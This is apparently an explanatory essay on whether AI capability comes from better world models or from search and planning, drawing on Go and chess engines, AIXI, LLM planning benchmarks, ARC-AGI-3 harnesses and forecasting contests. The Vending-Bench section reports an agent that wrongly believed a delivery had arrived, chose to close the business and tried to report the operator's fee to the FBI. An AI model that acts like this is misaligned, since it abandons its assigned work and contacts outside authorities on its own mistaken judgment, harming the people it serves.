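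AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, keeps every legal move available but spends most of its effort on the promising ones. DeepMind (2017) announced it as a program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network looks at a board and produces both a policy, in the form of a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the search uses them. For each move it stores the policy's probability P, the number of times N that it has tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions it has found beyond that move. It then repeats four steps:

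1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N), and keep doing this until reaching a position not yet examined.
2. Ask the network for that position's policy and value.
3. Add the value to the average Q of every move on the path, and add one to each N.
4. Return to the current position and start again.

When its time is up, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

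Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.2, and values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The scores below leave out a scaling factor that is the same for every move. Both values of Q start at zero, so A has the higher score and the search tries it first. The network gives the resulting position a value of −0.4. A's score is now −0.4 + 0.7/2 = −0.05, which is below B's 0.2, so the search tries B next. If the network gives that position a value of 0.3, B's score becomes 0.3 + 0.2/2 = 0.4, so after two steps the search favours B, even though the policy ranked it below A.

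### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured how much this search adds by entering both AlphaGo Zero and its network alone in a tournament. The full program had five seconds of thinking time per move, while the network alone played the move with the highest probability. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Both used the same trained network and played under the same fully known rules, so the 2,130-point difference came from search.

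The network alone came within 100 rating points of the first version of AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. Ruoss and colleagues later made similar comparisons in chess, using AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess in the same way, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. They played each chess network without search in two ways, and the table gives the better result. The Go and chess ratings are on different scales.

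| | Network alone | Same program with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 5 seconds per move) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations per move) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess, 400 simulations per move) | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the opposite experiment, Silver and colleagues kept the search and changed the network. They trained four networks on the same AlphaGo Zero games and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. A newer network design raised the rating by more than 600 points. Producing the policy and the value from one network instead of two added about 600 more, partly because a single network runs faster. Learned knowledge and search therefore both made a large difference while the rules stayed the same.

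They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting the moves and winners of professional games, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The human-trained network was more accurate about what people do, which is a poor guide to what wins in Go. The result is therefore consistent with the claim about model quality in its main sense, which concerns the consequences of actions.

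In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by knowledge gained in training. The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method, saved copies at different stages of training, and tested a selection of the copies on a nine-by-nine board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much computing during training, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computing during play. For example, a network that needed to search 64 positions per move could search about four instead. This exchange stops when the search is down to a single position, because the search cannot be reduced any further.

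Jones had expected extra computing to help much more during play than in training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. But training happens once and search happens at every move, so a program that will play many games can use less computing overall if it is trained longer. The rate at which one kind of computing can replace the other may be particular to Hex, because the game has very simple rules and Jones's best programs were already playing about perfectly on a board of this size.

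### Search stored in a network

Ruoss and colleagues took this exchange close to its limit. They collected ten million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The network rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. It also solved 95 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, although little more than 1 per cent of the starting positions in the set appeared in its training data.

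The network was weaker against other programs than against people, with a Lichess rating of 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from games against people and against programs may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. In a tournament they ran, the network was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

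The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent, so the player rated 2,895 used a little search.

Later networks have needed less help. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the Leela project that reaches grandmaster level using its policy alone. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. A related network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) can recognise a fortress, a defence that holds however long the stronger side manoeuvres. Search often handles fortresses poorly because looking a few moves further ahead never shows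 that the attack will fail.

A defender of the claim has a good reply based on these networks. Past search can be stored as knowledge, which is part of the model on the broad reading of model quality. Yudkowsky and Soares describe chess similarly in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They write that the rules fix every possible game, but that neither people nor Stockfish can see everything that follows from them, and that one can think of a stronger player as knowing more of these facts. On this view, Stockfish beats a person because it has a better model of chess.

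The stored knowledge that this reply relies on came partly from search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on the results of about 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move, and its network learned to match both the moves that the search favoured and the eventual winners. The improved network then guided a better search, which supplied better moves to learn from. The rules were complete and correct from the start, so none of this improvement came from more accurate predictions of what a move does. Skill that comes from search is still real skill, but it makes model quality in the broad sense partly a product of planning, so model quality cannot be offered as an alternative to planning.

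The other test is to put the network in positions unlike those it learned from. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. The network then played tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Although 99.4 per cent of its moves in Chess960 were still legal, it lost much of its advantage over a searching opponent, falling from 115 rating points above one of the weakened versions to 124 points below it.

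The network finished last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. That result is harder to interpret because the network's only input is the board, which doesn't indicate that the goal has changed.

Other results in the same study favour stored skill. The network solved 55 per cent of puzzles with unusual combinations of pieces, compared with 59 per cent of ordinary ones. On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in ordinary chess (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they lose strength in Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches both games in the same way. If so, unfamiliar positions are a disadvantage mainly against an opponent that can work things out afresh. (Search is not a complete protection,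 since weak-looking opponents have beaten strong Go programs that use it.)

### Ideal prediction and exhaustive planning

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI takes both prediction and planning to their limit. Hutter defines it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* for an agent that does not know what kind of world it is in. At each step k the agent takes an action a and receives an observation e, which includes a reward r. If it will act until step m, it chooses the action aₖ that achieves the maximum in

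max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

AIXI makes its predictions using ξ, which gives the probability of a series of observations if the agent takes a given series of actions. To calculate this probability, AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and discards those that do not fit what it has seen. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this weighted mixture of possible environments as AIXI's world model.

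The agent plans by alternating maxima and sums. Each maximum picks the agent's best action, and each sum averages over what might happen next, until the calculation has covered every possible future up to step m. If the agent knew the true probabilities, it could use them in place of ξ without changing the planning. Hutter states that tasks such as playing games cannot be reduced to prediction.

The prediction part is very good on its own. It builds on Solomonoff induction, which converges on the correct probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. If a predictor that already knew the process would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number that grows no faster than the square root of E.

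Leike and Hutter explain that Solomonoff induction and AIXI are both incomputable, so no computer can run either one, however much time it has. They also prove that no program can find even a nearly optimal plan in the very general class of environments that AIXI considers. Planning is easier when the environment is known and computable, because a program can then get arbitrarily close to the best plan, given enough time. Chess is such an environment, so planning in chess is difficult only because of the computing time it requires.

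AIXI is defined as able to plan without any limit on time or computation. In that idealised case, a system with a goal needs only an accurate model.

### Language models that receive the rules

Researchers can also give a language model the complete rules of a task and see whether it finds a plan. They write the rules in PDDL, a formal language for describing the objects, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. In a delivery task, for example, a truck can drive only between connected cities, and the goal might be to get a package from Paris to London. A separate program can check whether the plan works.

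For several years language models did badly at this, often in tests on PlanBench, a standard set of planning tasks. PlanBench is now too easy to separate the best systems. Its block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and any valid plan counted as a success. A second version of each task replaced every name with a random string but kept the rules. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks were solved by each of four language models and by Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won one track of the competition.

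| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

All of these systems received the same complete rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the differences. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. The result is less clear-cut than in chess because a language model, unlike a chess program, can read a rule correctly and still lose track of where the truck is after 50 steps. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from predicting the results of actions more accurately. The effect of the random names is hard to interpret for the same reason, since they could make it harder for a language model to keep track of the objects, to find a good plan, or both.

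The comparison with Scorpion Maidu was also uneven, because the planner had half an hour per task on one processor core while the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planner in only four of the eight domains with ordinary names, mainly those with repetitive action patterns. In Rovers, which involves managing resources, Gemini solved 16 tasks and the planner solved 31.

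Keeping the same language model and changing how it plans gives a cleaner comparison. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested language models on four sets of PlanBench tasks, first alone and then within a planning pipeline based on PDDL. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77 to 92 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75 to 90 per cent. GPT-5.4 also did much better with the pipeline, solving every task in three of the four sets. But Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve, and averaged about 97 per cent either way.

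A language model can also plan by reasoning for longer before it answers, its nearest equivalent to a longer search. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), yet solved 14 fewer tasks. The model might have done far worse without the longer reasoning, so this result doesn't show that it is useless. To measure the benefit, they would have had to give the same model the same tasks with different limits on its reasoning, as Jones did with search in Hex.

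In chess, reasoning in words has so far been a poor substitute for search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, from April 2026, reports that no language model is known to play at competition level by reasoning in language. A network less than a thousandth the size of the largest language models can reach grandmaster level if it trains on a chess engine's evaluations.

### When an added world model makes an agent worse

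Some researchers have tried to improve language agents by giving them a separate world model, which predicts the result of an intended action before the agent takes it. The agent can then choose a different action. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models in two text-based environments. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, and ScienceWorld has simple science tasks. Unlike a chess program, the agent does not start with the rules and has to discover some of them as it acts.

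The first model, RAWM-φ, bases its predictions on similar events from a fixed library. The second, ITP-I, simulates how events might unfold. The third, the researchers' own WorldEvolver, stores the outcomes of earlier actions and writes rules for itself when its predictions turn out wrong. It can also withhold low-confidence predictions from the agent, measuring confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of each prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two language models and two styles of agent, ReAct and ReflAct. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in at least one of five attempts.

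| | No added model | RAWM-φ | ITP-I | WorldEvolver, all predictions | WorldEvolver, confident ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B, ReAct | 23.9 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B, ReflAct | 26.1 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
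| ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 26B, ReAct | 44.4 | 43.3 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 26B, ReflAct | 42.2 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 65.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

Agents with RAWM-φ did worse than agents with no added model in all eight rows, and agents with ITP-I did worse in seven. Many of these differences are small. ALFWorld had only 134 tasks and ScienceWorld only 90, so a difference of 1.1 points in the latter is a single task. For GPT-5.4-mini, the reported confidence intervals for WorldEvolver overlap with those for no added model in every setting. The largest drop, in which ITP-I cut one agent's successes in ALFWorld from 67 tasks to 41, is harder to put down to chance.

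A defender of model quality can explain much of this. The language model already has some idea of what its actions will do, and a less accurate prediction from outside can override a good decision. In a separate test of single actions, Zhang and colleagues found that perfect predictions made one agent match a skilled player's choices more often than it did with no predictions, while noisy predictions made it match them less often.

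But WorldEvolver's last two columns show that success also depends on how the agent uses its predictions. Hiding the less confident predictions improved the result in all eight rows, by about three points on average, even though the prediction method stayed the same.

Large changes in accuracy could also have little effect on success. Zhang and colleagues erased WorldEvolver's memory at intervals instead of letting it build up from task to task. In ScienceWorld, with Gemma 4 26B, the share of predictions that exactly matched what happened fell from 52 to 21 per cent, but the agent's success rate fell by only about one point. The tests of accuracy and success were not identical, because in the success test the agent kept its memory through all five attempts at a task. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent misled by a wrong prediction may recover once it sees the real result.

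## Exploring, remembering and acting on what is known

An agent that starts without knowing the rules of its environment has to discover them, and watching is not always enough. Suppose a new employee sits opposite the entrance to an office. Whenever a visitor walks up, the receptionist presses a button and the door opens. The button might open the door, or a sensor might open it while the button rings the person the visitor has come to see. Even after a thousand visitors, both theories would have predicted every opening, because the receptionist never presses the button when nobody is outside. The new employee could find out which theory is right by pressing it once with nobody there.

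The employee predicts what she sees perfectly, but she has no data on P(s′ | s, a) when the state s is an empty doorstep and the action a is pressing the button. Watching can be enough when someone else varies the actions for reasons unrelated to the result. If the receptionist's child pressed the button at random all afternoon, the employee could learn what it does just by watching.

### When the worse-looking option pays

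Exploring usually means giving up some immediate reward. Suppose a market trader earns 50 a day at her usual pitch. A new pitch has a 20 per cent chance of earning her 80 a day and an 80 per cent chance of earning her 30. She would earn an average of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 a day there, so for a single day she should stay at her usual pitch.

If she has more days, she can try the new pitch once and then keep whichever is better. Each later day then earns her an average of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56.

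| Days | Stays at the usual pitch | Tries the new pitch once, then keeps the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 150 | 152 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 1,664 |

The trial pays off from the third day on. If one day's takings could mislead the trader, she would need a longer trial and more days to recover its cost. A trader who considers only that day's expected earnings when she chooses a pitch each morning never moves, even though her probabilities are correct. A rival with the same probabilities earns more by planning for the whole month and taking into account what she will learn on the first day.

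An ideal agent needs no special preference for novelty to explore. AIXI's formula averages over everything the agent might observe, so its planning already accounts for the value of information. Real systems plan much less thoroughly, and experiments are needed to determine whether they explore enough.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test exploration. Twenty-five are public, 55 are "semi-private" games that ARC Prize keeps for its own tests, and 55 are reserved for a competition. *Schema* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 squares, with later levels that recombine what the player met in earlier ones. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the player gets no instructions on what each action does, which object they control or what counts as winning.

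The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) caps at 115 per cent. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking does not count as an action, so an agent that tries every button to find out what a move will do loses most of the credit it would have kept by working it out first.

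ARC Prize got its baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described a harder baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. If the median player takes twice as many actions as the second-best, the easier baseline would multiply a low score by four, which is far too little to explain how much scores rose in 2026. These are results on the semi-private games:

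| Month in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The July and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that does not name the harness. Its entry for Astra matches the Provider Adapter score, so the November figures are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9 per cent and not with its 62.7. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7, not the 99.9 that many people used. Even the fair comparison shows an eightfold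 rise in two months.

Not every recent system does well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmarks in the series, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.81 per cent on the same three benchmarks. In the earlier two, the system is given worked examples and has to find the pattern behind them. These two systems can evidently infer a rule from evidence chosen for them, but they do badly when they have to collect the evidence themselves and use it efficiently.

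### One network, two kinds of memory

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day. Both came from the same trained network playing the same games, but the harnesses differed in what they carried over from one call to the next. A language model's network does not change during play, so it can use information from ten moves ago only if the harness sends that information back to it.

With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its visible notes, and those notes carry over to later calls. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between calls, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, this harness uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary.

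OpenAI had reported the effect of these two features in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of that too. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. (From ARC Prize's logs, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.)

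OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result. ARC Prize's own test of Astra is better evidence, and it covers six settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
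| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap hardly depends on that. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and the fuller memory than with maximum effort and its own notes. The fuller memory also cost less, at about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9 per cent, compared with $26,000 for the run with notes that scored 62.7 per cent. In the bottom row, the fuller memory raised the score by 61 points with effort set to "none". If that means the model did no private reasoning, preserved reasoning can't explain the gain, which must have come from the way the harness kept the rest of the conversation.

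The comparison rules out one version of the claim about model quality, in which the model is the trained network and its quality alone determines the result, because the score rose by more than a third of the scale while the network stayed fixed. But Astra's world model also includes the picture of each game that it builds and must store while playing. A harness that discards part of this picture leaves the agent with a less accurate model, so a defender of the claim can count Astra's improvement as a gain in model quality.

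That reply is partly right. Astra's notes recorded the objects, coordinates and rules that belong to a world model, but they also recorded unfinished plans, which are not part of one. An agent that forgets it was halfway through a plan can lose track of what to do next even if it knows every rule. One could separate the effects of losing plans and losing discovered rules by deleting one and keeping the other.

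A fair comparison also depends on what the harness contains. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Most of the 97.1 per cent came from human knowledge of the game. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge, since its features serve any long task. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argues that a truly general AI should not need human guidance made for a particular task, The Decoder reports. But ARC Prize also kept provider-specific settings out of its official scores to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the games were to test, and the Provider Adapter does some of the remembering for the model. ARC Prize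 now publishes scores for both harnesses and thinks a future general AI should manage with the Standard one.

Memory outside the network is not enough alone either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OpenClaw, a harness with memory and tools for running code, at 5.2 per cent on the public games in May 2026. DreamTeam, in which six agents share files and revise a world model written as a program, reached 38.1 per cent in the same month. The language models used in these entries also affect their scores, so the gap cannot be attributed to the world model alone.

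Other parts of ARC Prize's analysis favour the model-quality account. ARC Prize found that leading systems, once they understand how a game works, usually need about as many actions as people do. Before the launch, it had expected AI systems to need many more, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote simulators and planners for individual games, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Most of the difficulty in these games therefore seems to have been working out the rules.

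Notes can also carry that knowledge from one system to another. Agno, which sells tools for building agents, reports in *ARC-AGI-Arcade* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 per cent on the public games from scratch in Agno's harness, and 100 per cent with notes from earlier runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 per cent using Sol's notes. For comparison, its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 35 per cent on the semi-private games, though the games and probably the harness were different. A weaker system apparently does very well when it is told what a stronger one found out. However, notes on a finished game may contain the winning moves as well as the rules, and a system can copy those moves without understanding the game.

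All of this evidence comes from deterministic games with a fixed goal. ARC Prize itself warns that these games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Learning first, then using it

An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects both exploration and execution, so a poor result could come from either. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Archana Warrier and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure that puts the two in separate phases. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward and without knowing what the later test will be. It then takes a scored test in a related environment.

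AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds. In each, the agent is tested on predicting a hidden part of what it will see, planning how to reach a given state, and noticing that the rules have changed. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three leading AI models from 2025, and the people did better. More computing helped the models in some worlds but not in others, which suggests that they often lacked the right observations and could not make up for this by thinking longer. These models came well before the jump on ARC-AGI-3, so the human lead may not have lasted.

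An agent can also have the right answer in front of it and do something else. Thomas Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap* in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). They gave language models repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs, a longer version of the market trader's problem. A standard rule for such choices adds a bonus to options that the agent has seldom tried. In its usual form, an option's score after t choices is

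average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. If one option has averaged 6 over twenty tries and another paid 5 on its only try, their scores are about 6.6 and 7.5, so the rule picks the second.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model followed the rule only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made the *greedy* choice, the option that had given the best rewards so far.

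Like the commuter who knows the bicycle's record but takes the bus from habit, the models calculated correctly and then did not act on the results. Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models on their own written reasoning, with rewards for good choices. The models explored more, though still too little, and the gap between their reasoning and their actions narrowed. Making a model try every option at the start also helped a great deal, so the models could use evidence fairly well once they were forced to collect it. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments do show that a model can reason correctly without acting on its reasoning, and that training on the results of actions can reduce this problem.

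### A long run of easy decisions

Some tasks are hard only because they are long. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and refills the machine. None of these decisions is difficult, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than the model can read at once. The agent therefore gets tools for saving and looking up notes.

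Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average in the original tests, ending with about $2,200 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some never got back to work. In one run, Claude assumed a delivery had arrived before it had. When it couldn't find the goods, it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

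The trouble began with a false belief about the world, which supports model quality as an explanation. But the agent went a long time without correcting that belief, even though it was easy to correct. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory was not the obvious cause either. Unlike Sol in ARC-AGI-3, these agents had ways to keep records, but they often failed to use them well.

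Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, which Andon Labs attributed partly to its skill at finding cheap suppliers and partly to its persistence in working at the same rate all year. GPT-5.1 earned much less. In one case it paid a supplier before settling the order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000. Later models may well have passed that, and Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Early models failed mostly because they did not carry on sensibly. As models stopped breaking down, judgement about prices and suppliers explained more of the difference between them.

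### Whether a world model can act

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might behave, thinks that a learned world model in such a system can do nothing of consequence without reinforcement learning. He credits the cortex, which he thinks learns the world model, with most of what makes human intelligence special, and he does not think the brain's reward system is especially clever. But the world model has to be attached to something that favours some thoughts and actions over others. The achievements that would make such an AI matter, such as founding a large company, take years of acting, learning from the results and acting again.

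One critic answers that engineers could add ordinary planning methods to a good world model. A self-driving car with a reliable model of its surroundings for the next 30 seconds would be extremely useful, and would need no elaborate learned policy. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, because Byrnes counts as reinforcement learning some methods that the critic calls classical AI, including ones that learn how good a situation is from what follows it. Neither claims that a world model can act on its own.

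Another reply does not rely on a separate planner. If a system can predict what people will write and do, a user can ask it what a competent person would do next and carry out the answer, using the prediction as a policy. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, trained only to predict Stockfish's evaluations, plays well in much this way. So a system can act well without any reinforcement learning of its own, and if Byrnes's view implies otherwise, it is wrong.

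But this reply still relies on more than model quality. Something has to ask the question, carry out the answer and ask again, which is the work of a harness. The competence behind the answer also has a source, which is search for Stockfish and, for people, largely acting and seeing what happens. A predictor of human choices therefore has no obvious way to surpass the best people it imitates. In Go, for example, the network that predicted professional moves most accurately lost to the self-taught one.

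Unfamiliar situations are even harder for a system that only predicts what an expert would do. An expert who knows what the button at the office entrance does will either press it or leave it alone. A system that does not know what the button does cannot tell which the expert would choose, and if it guesses, it will act with unjustified confidence. It is more useful to consider what a competent newcomer would do, which is to press the button once and watch the door.

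## How accurate AI forecasts are and how far ahead they reach

Forecasting tournaments come close to testing prediction on its own. Entrants give probabilities for events they cannot influence, such as an election result or next month's oil price, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. AI systems trailed the best human forecasters in 2024 and 2025, but most of that gap closed during 2026.

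### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a contest with 500 yes-or-no questions per round. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions suit language models because it helps to look up a lot of data and work out how often something has happened before.

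The human standard is the median forecast of 39 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered a set of questions in July 2024. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched this standard on dataset questions in May, and that a system from the company Cassi AI now ranked above it on market questions. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for June and August, so both results came slightly earlier than projected.

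"Parity" here means that the data do not show a difference. FRI calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one it observed if each system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The result was 41 per cent for Cassi's system, 16 and 15 per cent for two from xAI, and 14 per cent for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this figure is below 5 per cent. A higher figure does not establish that two forecasters are equally good, since a small real difference can easily go undetected. FRI described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

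The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so FRI adjusts their scores for difficulty. It measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. An entrant's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the market's, so a negative score means it beat the market. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores from FRI's published data. On the 57 market questions whose outcomes are known, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.022 on the questions it answered.

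### What Good Judgment objects to

*Not So Fast* appeared eight days after FRI's announcement. It was published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, and objected that AI systems keep improving while the human standard stays fixed in July 2024. The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this by comparing each side with the market prices of its own time. But if prices have become more accurate since 2024, the superforecasters were compared with less accurate prices than the AI systems were, and the fixed standard overstates their skill.

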